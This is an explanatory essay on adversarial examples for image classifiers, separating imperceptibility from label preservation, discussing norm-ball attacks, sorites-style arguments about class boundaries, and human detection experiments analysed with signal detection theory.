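# Imperceptible and Label-Preserving Perturbations: Two Separate Conditions on Adversarial Examples

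## What an adversarial example is and where the human observer comes in

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known one, a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern of noise added. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled the original photograph correctly but labelled the altered one a gibbon. A person sees no difference between the two pictures, and would still say that the altered one shows a panda. These are separate observations, but much of the research on adversarial examples has treated them as one.

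Some researchers study adversarial examples because attackers might use them. For example, an attacker might slightly edit a malicious program so that a detector passes it but it still does its damage. Other researchers are interested in the gap between machine and human perception, which has narrowed slowly. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision after more than a decade of work.

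### Classifiers, perturbations and norms

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label, or class, from a fixed list. An image input is a row of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values in total. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. The classifier computes a score for every class from these values and returns the class with the highest score. Developers train it on labelled images, adjusting the network's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the loss, a quantity that is large when the scores favour a wrong class.

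The unmodified image is the clean input, x. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, which holds one change for each colour value, and gets the modified input x' = x + δ. To say how large a perturbation is, researchers reduce δ to a single number with a norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

- The L0 norm is the number of pixels that change, however much each one changes.
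- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value.

The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as larger. A perturbation that moves all 150,528 values by 8/255 has an L∞ norm of 8/255, or about 0.031, and an L2 norm of (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2. A perturbation that only changes a single pixel from black to white has an L∞ norm of 1, which is about 32 times as large, but an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.7, which is about a seventh as large.

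The norm ball around x is the set of all inputs within a chosen distance ε of it, and ε is called the perturbation budget. Under L∞ the ball is a cube, because each colour value may change by up to ε independently of the others. Under L2, a large change to one value leaves less of the budget for the rest. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust models with budgets taken from earlier literature. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, the budget is 8/255 under L∞ or 0.5 under L2. For ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it is 4/255 under L∞. Neither CIFAR-10 ball contains the other. The L2 ball includes an image in which one colour value has moved halfway across its range, which the L∞ ball excludes, and the L∞ ball includes images at an L2 distance of 1.7, well beyond the L2 budget of 0.5.

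Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no norm perfectly measures what looks similar to a person. Norms also don't reliably track what an image depicts. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. Under L2, the closest two images of different digits were a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to another 4 produced an image 4.8 away from the original that still showed the same digit. A change that preserves the digit can therefore be larger in L2 than one that alters it. Under L∞, the noise was smaller, at 0.3, than the distance between the closest pair of different digits, at 0.76.

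### How an attack searches the ball

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and may do. In most work on norm balls, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its parameters, and may submit any input in the ball. The attacker's goal is to find one that the network gets wrong.

Trying random inputs works badly. An attacker who has the model's parameters can do much better by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as each colour value increases. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates this with a picture of an aeroplane. The attacker finds the direction in which the probability of "cat" increases, then changes the picture slightly in that direction.

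The fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda, does this in one step. It moves every colour value by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes have such a large effect. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε so that all the changes push the output the same way shifts the output by ε·m·n. The shift grows with n, which is very large for images, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. Perturbing MNIST digits this way with ε = 0.25 gave one simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

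In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used a stronger search, projected gradient descent. It begins at a random point in the ball and takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign. If the step moves any colour value more than ε from its original, the algorithm moves that value back to the limit. Then it computes a new gradient and steps again. The whole search is often repeated from several starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. The conjecture does not rule out a rare, much worse input somewhere in the ball.

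That possibility affects how to read robust accuracy, the standard score. Croce and colleagues define it as the fraction of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. Computing this exactly for norm balls is intractable in general, so evaluators estimate it by attacking the classifier. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks: two versions of projected gradient descent that maximise different losses, one attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and one that needs no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the classifier mislabel. The share of test images still classified correctly after all four is the reported robust accuracy. This figure is an upper bound on the true value, because a stronger attack might succeed on some of the remaining images.

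*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the leaderboard's results. The 98 models on the CIFAR-10 board, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, average 87.5% accuracy on clean images and 53.4% under attack. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, so attacks within that budget turn its predictions from right to wrong on almost a fifth of all test images. On ImageNet, at half that budget, 30 models average 73.1% and 46.7%.

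All of these percentages depend on what counts as the correct class. People labelled the clean image, and the evaluator assigns the same label to every image in the ball around it.

### Two definitions

The term "adversarial example" dates from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest perturbation, under L2, that would make a network return a class of their choosing. They made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a varied set of pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, less than two steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. They described the perturbations as imperceptible, but their evidence was the printed pairs of images, and they did not test viewers. They counted the network's new answer as an error because, they argued, a small perturbation cannot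 change the category of the object in an image.

The 2013 notion starts from a clean original and an observer who notices no change. The original label is taken to remain correct because the change is tiny. Elsewhere in the paper, Szegedy and colleagues write more carefully that imperceptibly tiny perturbations "do not normally change the underlying class", which allows for exceptions.

Research on fooling classifiers did not require changes to be as small as possible until the work on neural networks. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, trace the research back to 2004, when computer scientists defeated simple spam filters by editing the text of e-mails. In that early research, an attacker could alter every character of the message.

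Goodfellow, who was one of Szegedy's co-authors and says that he coined the term, later dropped the requirement. The OpenAI post, which he wrote with Nicolas Papernot and four others, defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". The definition includes no condition about a clean original, distance, or what anyone can see. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow illustrated this with a photograph he had taken of an apple in a mesh bag, which a state-of-the-art vision model gave a single tag, "material". The photograph counts as an adversarial example by his definition because he had deliberately looked for a setting that would confuse the model, although he had altered no pixels and there was no change for anyone to notice.

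The definition also includes inputs that were designed to cause a mistake but don't. Goodfellow wanted this because otherwise every model would have a 100% error rate on adversarial examples by definition, and no one could use that rate to compare models.

Researchers still use both definitions. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopted the broad definition and noted that most recent papers stated or implied a narrower one, which they traced in part to Szegedy and colleagues. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject the way it was done in 2013, with two inputs so similar that a person takes them for identical pictures. The definition from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, falls between the two. It requires similarity to the original, for example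 by a distance metric, and adds that the modified inputs are "often" imperceptible to humans.

### The observer and the labeller

The broad definition still involves people, even though it drops the observer who might notice a change. It depends on the word "mistake", and a mistake requires a right answer. For some tasks, the right answer does not depend on human opinion. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of whether a number is prime. Recognising objects in pictures has no such independent check, so researchers rely on human labels. Goodfellow insists that these only approximate the truth, since people also make errors and fall for optical illusions. In practice, though, researchers treat the labellers' consensus as the oracle, meaning whatever determines an input's true class.

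A human can therefore be an observer, who might notice a change to the image, or a labeller, who decides what the image shows. The MNIST digits in the same 2014 paper show the difference between these roles. The panda does not, because a change nobody can see gives a labeller no reason to change the label. For the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.007, which matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. For MNIST they used 0.25, about 64 steps out of 255, on the grounds that each pixel of a digit records little more than "ink" or "no ink" and that people read the modified digits without difficulty. An observer would see the change at once, but a labeller would still give the digit the same label.

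Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations made to fool computer models would also mislead people. They showed 38 participants images for about 63 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 steps out of 255. The experimenters chose this size so that people could notice the change on the screen but, given unlimited time, would still assign the image its original class. The perturbations did influence the participants' choices. To decide which choices were mistakes, the experimenters used the human label of the clean image as the correct answer. They point out that if adversarial examples had to be imperceptible, none could exist for humans, because changing a person's classification already changes what that person perceives.

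Researchers also refer to the human in both roles, as observer and as labeller, when they justify the norm ball. Mądry and colleagues chose their set of allowed perturbations to capture "perceptual similarity between images", which depends on what the observer sees. Croce and colleagues use the same kind of L∞ ball, but they rely on perturbation budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same, which is for the labeller to judge.

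Some recent work separates the role of observer from that of labeller. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that ignore norm limits, for instance by recolouring part of a photograph. It requires that annotators give the modified image the same label as the original, and that people rate it as no more tampered-with than genuine images, within a set tolerance. An image might well meet the first requirement and fail the second. Two separate conditions therefore apply to a perturbation. It is label-preserving if the labeller's answer does not change, and imperceptible if the observer does not notice it.

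## Two conditions: nobody sees the change, and the class stays the same

### Defining each condition

A perturbation that changes a clean input x into x' is imperceptible to a given observer in a given viewing situation if the observer cannot tell x' from x better than by guessing. An experimenter can test this by showing the observer pairs of images, identical in half of the pairs, and asking whether the two images differ. An observer who is right only about half the time has not seen the change.

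The viewing situation covers how long the observer looks, how hard they try and what instructions they have. Someone who flips between two pictures on a good monitor, knowing that an attacker has altered one, will notice changes they would miss while scrolling on a phone. The observer can also be software. *The Attack Generator* (Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attacks that must go unnoticed by people from attacks that must evade detection software, which may look for irregularities in the input, the output or the network's internal activity.

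Label preservation relates x and x' to an oracle instead. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the oracle O as a function that takes any image and returns either one of the classes or ⊥, the answer for an image they call "un-labelable". In a digit task, ⊥ is the right answer for a picture that shows no digit. A perturbation is label-preserving if

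O(x') = O(x)

The equation contains no term for distance or for what anyone can see. Smearing a 3 into an unreadable blot violates the equation because the answer changes from 3 to ⊥, even though the blot is not a different digit.

Researchers differ on how to define the oracle that decides an image's true class. Fazlija and colleagues use the label that annotators choose most often. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) assumes a true labelling function that covers only a limited domain of images, and ignores perturbations that lead outside it. In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) wants experts or accurate physical measurements, rather than the average person, to determine the class.

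### An image for each combination

The panda from the previous section meets both conditions, at least as far as anyone can judge from the printed pictures.

Muthukumar and colleagues use a photograph of rose hips to illustrate visible changes that preserve the label. They applied noise, motion blur and extra colour saturation, each with an L∞ norm of 240/255, which is nearly the full range of pixel values. The changes are obvious, but the picture still shows rose hips. A fourth change with the same L∞ norm turned the photograph into an image of another class.

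Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 of its pixels change. This fails both conditions, since the new strokes are easy to see and the digit is different. They also show a photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple has replaced the bird, a change with an L2 norm of 19. Beside it is the goldfinch with random noise of the same L2 norm, which they describe as imperceptible. An observer with the clean photograph alongside might well see the noise, since an L2 norm of 19 spread over 224 by 224 pixels comes to about 12 steps out of 255 per colour value.

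The remaining combination is an invisible change that alters the class. Steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside other files, can produce such a change. A sender can hide text in a holiday photograph by altering only the last binary digit of some colour values, so that no value moves by more than one step out of 255. The photograph looks the same with or without the message, but the two versions belong in different classes if the classifier's task is to detect hidden messages.

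A natural objection is that this task is unusual, because nobody would do it by looking. For ordinary tasks, such as naming the animal in a picture, an invisible change does seem certain not to change the class.

### Whether an invisible change can alter the class

Papers often treat this as obvious. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), on a neural network that reads CT scans, states the imperceptibility requirement in terms of the class and location that a human perceives. It concludes that a perturbation meeting the requirement alters neither the perceptual nor the semantic content of the scan. Spelled out, the reasoning needs four premises:

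1. The observer cannot tell x' from x.
2. The right class depends only on how an image looks.
3. The labellers see no more than the observer does.
4. If two images look the same and one of them looks like a 3, so does the other.

The labellers therefore give both images the same class. The hidden message violates premise 2. Premise 4 sounds like a truism, and Fara (2001), in *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites*, treats a closely related claim as a truism: if two things look the same and one looks red, the other looks red too.

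Imperceptible changes don't always preserve the label, even for digits. We can turn the 3 into the 5 that differs from it in 20 pixels by moving one pixel at a time, by one grey level out of 255, towards its final value. This takes at most 20 × 255 = 5,100 changes and produces a sequence of images x₀, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Nobody can see the difference between one image and the next. If imperceptible changes always preserved the label, then O(x₀) = O(x₁), O(x₁) = O(x₂), and so on up to O(xₙ), which would make the 3 and the 5 the same digit. They are different digits, so the label must change between at least two neighbouring images that nobody can tell apart.

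This is a version of the sorites paradox, usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, yet a million grains make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) uses the word "tolerance" for the supposed property of vague words behind the puzzle. A word is tolerant if, whenever it applies to one thing, it also applies to anything only slightly different. Researchers who say that invisible changes cannot alter the class assume that class names are tolerant.

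The paradox also has a version for continuous quantities, in which points that are close enough together must share a description. *From real analysis to the sorites paradox via reverse mathematics* (2025) explains that this version yields a contradiction only with an extra assumption, roughly that the number line has no gaps. The argument for digital images doesn't need that assumption because the path from the 3 to the 5 has finitely many steps.

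The straddling pair also causes a problem for robustness scores. Suppose that xₖ really is a 3, its neighbour really is a 5, and a classifier labels both correctly. An evaluator who starts from xₖ would count the neighbour as a successful attack, because the classifier's answer changed under an invisible perturbation. An evaluator who starts from the neighbour would count xₖ as one. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) asks whether the usual definition should treat the original as the adversarial point from its neighbour's side. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that the problem arises because robust accuracy compares the classifier's answer on the modified image with the true class of the clean one, so it measures stability and not correctness.

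### Two replies and what they save

The small-steps argument assumes that the oracle assigns a digit to every image on the path, but real labellers would find some of the images in the middle unreadable. If the oracle can answer ⊥ for those images, its answers run 3, 3, …, ⊥, ⊥, …, 5, 5. If the stretch of ⊥ is long enough, no single invisible change turns a 3 into a 5.

Muthukumar and colleagues get the same effect by assuming that the set of images in each class is open, which means that every image in the class is surrounded by some ball of images that also belong to it. A space without gaps cannot be divided into two or more open sets of this kind, so their domain must have gaps between the classes, and every continuous path from one class to another must leave the domain. Perturbations that leave the domain don't count as adversarial. However, the gaps may be narrow, and an invisible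 change could still cross a narrow gap into another class.

Allowing ⊥ also creates a new boundary. Somewhere on the path, the oracle labels one image a 3 and an indistinguishable neighbor unreadable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same objection to logics that add an "indeterminate" value between true and false, which is that vagueness gives no more reason to expect two sharp boundaries than one. The ⊥ answer therefore protects against invisible changes from one class to another, but not against invisible changes from a class to ⊥.

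The other reply is to stop assuming that the oracle gives a single answer, and to count how many labellers choose each class. On ordinary images they nearly all agree. When Tramèr and colleagues showed labellers 100 unmodified MNIST digits, all of them gave the same answer on 98, and over 90% agreed on the other two. People disagree more about images made to be ambiguous between classes. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which pairs of robust classifiers gave conflicting labels. Ten people judged each picture, choosing one of the two labels and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Participants agreed with one another on about 81% of judgements, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

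Along the path from the 3 to the 5, the share of labellers who answer "3" should fall from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. Over 5,100 steps, that is an average of 0.02 percentage points per step, and even if the whole fall took place within 100 steps, it would average one point per step. No single step makes a large difference to how people label the image. The sudden change of class comes from the rule that turns shares into a label, such as Fazlija and colleagues' rule of taking the most common answer, or the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required before counting a class as changed.

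This gives a weaker implication that holds. Suppose no invisible change moves the share of labellers choosing any class by more than η. Then the leading class can lose at most η and its nearest rival can gain at most η, so an image whose leading class is ahead by more than 2η keeps its label. If η is one percentage point, a lead of more than two points is enough, so a digit on which every labeller agrees keeps its label under any invisible change, while one on which they split 50 to 49 may not.

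*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether η is really small. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, one perturbed to push neural networks towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck", and were asked which looked more like a cat. They could look for as long as they liked. When no colour value had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, they chose the copy perturbed towards the named class on 52% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A neural network not used to make the perturbations chose that copy on 85.3% of trials. Other participants, who classified single images, made few errors even with perturbations of 16 steps.

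So tiny changes push people's judgements in a consistent direction, but far too weakly to change what they would call the picture. The experiment measures η imperfectly, because choosing between two copies is a more sensitive test than labelling one. Some of the perturbations were also visible. In a control experiment, participants found the perturbed images more distorted than images with the same noise mirrored left to right.

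The 52% also shows how much depends on what "cannot tell apart" means. Suppose that 51% of labellers call one image a 3 and 50% say the same of its neighbour. With enough labellers, this gap would reveal that the images differ. They are therefore distinguishable on a strict standard, where two images are indistinguishable only if no test with any number of people could separate them. On this standard, the implication holds by definition. Strict indistinguishability also passes along a chain: if x₀ is indistinguishable from x₁, and x₁ from x₂, then x₀ is indistinguishable from x₂. The path from the 3 to the 5 must therefore contain at least one step that is detectable in principle. Fara similarly argues, against most philosophers, that looking the same passes along a chain in this way.

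Experimenters cannot apply the strict standard because they have limited participants and trials. They can only report that observers did no better than chance. Differences too small for that test to detect can add up over many steps, so the small-steps argument succeeds against the standard people actually use.

Labels can also depend on whether labellers see the images together or one at a time. Philosophers called contextualists note that people describe two neighbouring items the same way when considering them together, but might describe them differently one at a time. Two similar digits on either side of a class boundary would probably get the same label side by side, but might get different labels in separate sessions. Since labellers normally see images one at a time, agreement on pairs would not show that imperceptible changes preserve the label.

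An invisible change therefore reliably preserves the class when people judge the class by eye, the labellers see no more than the observer, and the labellers agree on the clean image by a comfortable margin. A clear photograph of a panda meets all three requirements.

### Hard cases

Some classes depend on how an image was made. If photographs of identical twins are labelled by name, the correct label is the name of the twin who was photographed, which no labeller can tell from the image. Adding noise to the photograph, visible or not, doesn't change who was photographed, so the class stays the same. With hidden messages, by contrast, an invisible change altered the class. The correct class is less clear once an editor has changed the photograph so much that it records no real scene. Elsayed and colleagues note that it is philosophically difficult to define the real class of an image that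 is not a picture of a real object.

The downy woodpecker and the hairy woodpecker have very similar plumage, and birdwatchers tell them apart partly by the length of the bill. Lengthening the bill in an image by a few pixels could turn one species into the other. A casual viewer would notice nothing, but an ornithologist would give the image a new label. This breaks premise 3, because the labeller sees more than the observer. If the classes were "bird" and "mammal", the same edit would be label-preserving for both viewers. ImageNet has many narrow classes, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". Elsayed and colleagues merged some of them into six familiar ones, including dog, cat and spider, because they didn't expect typical people to be able to name the originals.

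A photograph of a dog with a ball has at least two reasonable labels. If it is labelled "dog" in the data set and a perturbation makes the classifier answer "ball", an attacker could claim success although the classifier has made no mistake. Fazlija and colleagues exclude such images by assuming that each clean image has exactly one correct label. Alternatively, the oracle could return a set of labels, here dog and ball. A perturbation is then label-preserving if the set stays the same, and the classifier errs only if its answer is outside the set. This also avoids some spurious label changes. If half of the labellers say "dog" and half say "ball", slightly dimming the ball could change the most common answer, even though both objects are still there.

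A company that prints photographs might want a classifier to reject noisy ones. Adding visible grain to a clean picture of a cat changes the correct label from "clean" to "noisy", but the same grain preserves the label for a classifier that names animals. If people judge the noise by eye, label preservation and imperceptibility nearly coincide in the noise task, because grain that nobody can see does not make a clean photograph look noisy. If the company instead measures noise with software and rejects everything above a fixed threshold, an imperceptible change can alter the label, because invisible grain can raise a photograph's measured noise above the threshold.

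In Elsayed and colleagues' 63-millisecond experiment, a rapid series of high-contrast patterns followed each image and cut short further processing. The experimenters made the perturbations using ten neural networks, each with an added layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. In one condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane, perturbed so that the networks would classify it as a dog, and have to say whether it was a cat or a dog. They picked the class that the perturbation favoured more often than chance.

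In another condition, the correct answer was one of the options, and 29 of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs were less accurate on perturbed images than on clean ones. Noise degrades any picture, so the experimenters also showed images with the same perturbation flipped upside down, and 22 of the 35 did worse when it was not flipped. Veerabadran and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, estimated that the unflipped perturbation raised error rates by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped one.

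Borji objects that the effects are small, that they are less surprising once the perturbation is visible, and that distortions such as blur might explain them. The flipped control partly addresses these objections, because flipping keeps the amount and texture of the noise the same. But, as Veerabadran and colleagues concede, it does not rule out that the unflipped noise happened to cover important parts of the animal. In a version with no time limit, 50 online participants still made more errors on the perturbed cats and dogs (13.5%) than on the flipped control (8.9%).

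Elsayed and colleagues ask whether they had fooled people or changed the true class of the images. They answer that an unhurried person would generally still give the original label, so the hurried participants were mistaken. The untimed errors suggest that this holds for most of the images but perhaps not all. The answer also depends on using unhurried people as the oracle. If the judgement at 63 milliseconds determined the class instead, any perturbation that changed the majority's choice would have changed the class, and nobody would have been fooled. For the same reason, the researchers say, anyone who wants to fool people with unlimited time will need a better source of truth than human labelling.

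The set of allowed answers is also part of the oracle. Someone who sees an aeroplane and may only say "cat" or "dog" cannot answer ⊥. The allowed answers matter in a dispute about whether people and neural networks see adversarial images alike. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could anticipate the labels that networks give to such images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to the choice of images and the small number of answers offered, and reports that agreement fell to near chance when the experiments controlled for these. Guessing what a machine would call an image is also a different task from saying what the image shows.

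Label preservation therefore depends on the task, including who decides the correct label and which labels they can choose from, while imperceptibility depends on the observer and the viewing conditions.

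## Spotting a change with the original beside it and without

An experiment on imperceptibility measures different things depending on whether observers can see the original. If they see a photograph next to its original, they only have to find a difference, but if they see it alone, they have to decide whether it looks the way an untouched photograph should. Researchers have tested people on both tasks, and papers often use "imperceptible" for either result.

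### Three questions for an observer

In side-by-side detection, the observer judges whether two images differ, which doesn't require knowing what photographs normally look like. If every colour value in a copy is raised by 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, the copy differs from the original, although nothing in it looks wrong.

In no-reference detection, the observer sees one image and has to say whether somebody tampered with it. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people did this task.

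Experimenters can also ask whether an image looks normal, without mentioning tampering. In the user study for *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants saw each picture for two seconds and rated its artifacts from 1 to 5, with originals mixed in.

Whether an image looks wrong is a separate question from whether someone has altered it. A faded holiday snapshot looks wrong, but nobody has tampered with it. A photograph with a colour filter may look fine, although somebody has altered nearly every pixel.

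What people notice also depends on their instructions. In *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024), people had to find out why a neural network was failing. Most of them blamed the images, but only 9% noticed the noise the attack had left in them. Instructions also define what counts as tampering. Fazlija and colleagues showed participants a photograph with a social-media filter as an example of a modified image, and told them that a picture that looks straight out of the camera is probably unmodified. Someone without those instructions might notice a filter but not think it worth reporting.

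### Seeing better and being readier to say "modified"

When people judge single images, their answers depend on how well they see and on how readily they say "modified". Someone who flags every image catches every modified one without having told any of them apart. Experimenters therefore mix in clean images and record two numbers. The hit rate is the share of modified images that the observer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean images that the observer flags. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such judgements, combines them into a measure of discriminability called d′ ("d-prime"):

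d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

The formula assumes a simple model of the observer. Every image gives the observer some impression of oddness, which varies among both clean and modified images but is stronger on average for modified ones. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The observer says "modified" whenever the impression exceeds some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but does not change d′.

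Suppose one observer flags 80% of modified images and 20% of clean ones, while a more cautious observer flags 52% and 5%. The cautious observer catches far fewer modified images, but d′ is about 1.7 for both, so they distinguish modified images from clean ones equally well and differ only in their cut-offs. The measure of the cut-off is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], which is higher for people who are more reluctant to say "modified". It is 0 for the first observer and about 0.8 for the cautious one.

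People's cut-off for calling a recording noisy shifts easily. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) asked people whether recordings of speech contained noise. People reported noise in 19% of the clean recordings when the perturbations in the experiment were faint, but in 6% when the perturbations were obvious, presumably because clean speech sounded clean by comparison.

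Some designs avoid the problem by forcing a choice. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people had to pick the one altered image out of five. Someone guessing would be right 20% of the time, whether they were suspicious or trusting.

### The same attacks with the original, with samples and with nothing

*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people spot the same attacks in different situations. The study used 20 attacks published by other researchers. Ten were evasion attacks, which fool a trained classifier, as in the panda example. The other ten were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a network or its training data so that the network gives a chosen label whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a small black-and-white square. Some attacks spread faint noise over the whole image, usually with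 a budget of 8/255. Others pasted a patch onto part of the image or transformed all of it, for instance with a colour filter. The attacks were run on six datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, a collection of German traffic signs and three collections of digits in colour.

The study used three questionnaires, each with 20 items. In the first, people saw an original image paired with another and said whether the two looked identical. About a tenth of the pairs were identical. In the second, people saw three clean images from a dataset and then judged other images from it as benign or suspicious. In the third, people made the same judgment without any clean samples to refer to.

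The participants were computer science students at three institutions, in their final undergraduate years or in graduate school. They returned 1,526 questionnaires containing 30,369 judgements, split almost evenly among the three situations. Liu and colleagues also tried using paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but stopped after 200 questionnaires because the workers called about half of the pairs different whether the images were identical or completely unlike.

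| What the observer had | Modified images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.23% | formula does not fit |
| Three sample images | 62.2% | 12.46% | 1.46 |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.70% | 1.18 |

Detection fell by almost 14 points when people couldn't see the original, then rose by almost 6 points when the samples were removed too. Liu and colleagues had expected people with neither to do worst. They attribute the rise to people flagging images more readily without a reference, so that they wrongly flag more clean images but miss fewer modified ones. They therefore reject a claim from earlier papers that novices who don't know the dataset are likely to miss adversarial examples.

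The pooled rates allow a check on this reading:

- With samples: d′ = z(0.622) − z(0.1246) = 0.31 + 1.15 = 1.46
- With nothing: d′ = z(0.679) − z(0.237) = 0.46 + 0.72 = 1.18

c falls from 0.42 for people with samples to 0.13 for people with nothing. Liu and colleagues are right that people with nothing were readier to call an image suspicious, but they were no better at telling modified images from clean ones, and seem to have been somewhat worse. If they had been as cautious as the people with samples, their d′ of 1.18 would have given them a hit rate of about 51%, well below the other group's 62.2%.

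The unfamiliar observers, who had no samples, missed fewer modified images because they distrusted more images of every kind. Suppose that 100 images in a collection of 10,000 are modified. At these rates, people with samples would flag 62 of the modified images and about 1,230 clean ones, while people without samples would flag 68 and about 2,350. They would catch six more modified images but raise more than 1,100 extra false alarms. Their higher detection rate is therefore weak grounds for rejecting the claim about novices.

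WaNet, a backdoor attack that bends the image very slightly and was among the hardest to spot, shows the effect more clearly. People flagged it 28.5% of the time with the original, 17.8% with samples and 32.6% with nothing. With the pooled false-alarm rates, d′ for WaNet is about 0.23 with samples and 0.27 with nothing, so almost all of the rise between those two conditions comes from greater suspicion. Judged by detection rates alone, WaNet would seem harder to find with the original than with nothing.

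### How far the d′ figures can be trusted

The rates behind these figures are averages over all the attacks and all six datasets. On MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits over patches of photographs, the share of clean images flagged was 30.3% among people with samples and 48.8% among people with nothing. On ImageNet, false alarms stayed below 5.5% in every situation. Mixing datasets with such different false-alarm rates lowers the pooled d′. For example, if two datasets each have a true d′ of 1.5, pooling them gives a d′ of 1.29 when their false-alarm rates are 5% and 30%, and 1.09 when the rates are 5% and 50%.

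False alarms seem to have varied more between datasets for people without the original, so pooling the datasets could explain part of the gap in d′ between 1.46 and 1.18. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because MNIST-M was the most extreme of the six datasets. Settling this would require computing d′ for each dataset separately. The finding that people without the original were more suspicious is safer, since it shows directly in the false alarms.

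The formula also doesn't fit the side-by-side task, because it assumes that an observer compares one impression with a cut-off. An observer judging a pair considers the gap between two impressions, which can go in either direction. In a standard model of this task, the observer says "different" whenever the gap exceeds some limit. For people with the original, that model gives a d′ of about 3.7, while the formula gives 2.33 from the same rates. Both figures are well above 1.46, so the original clearly helped, but the estimated size of the benefit depends on the model.

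The students were also an unusual audience. Liu and colleagues chose them to stand in for system administrators and users of machine learning, some already knew about adversarial attacks, and all were looking for something wrong. They worked quickly, taking a median of 66 seconds for 20 images in the questionnaire with samples and 91 seconds for 20 pairs. The small images appeared at four times their original size, which also enlarged every altered pixel. Participants who saw neither samples nor originals still had some reference, because after several images they would have had some idea of what the rest looked like.

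### Invisible and inconspicuous

Liu and colleagues describe a successful attack differently depending on whether the observer has the original image. The perturbation must be invisible if the observer can compare the two images; otherwise, the modified image only has to be visually benign, meaning that it matches what the observer expects a normal image to look like. Such a change is inconspicuous, so someone who sees only the modified image has no reason to suspect it, even if it would be obvious beside the original.

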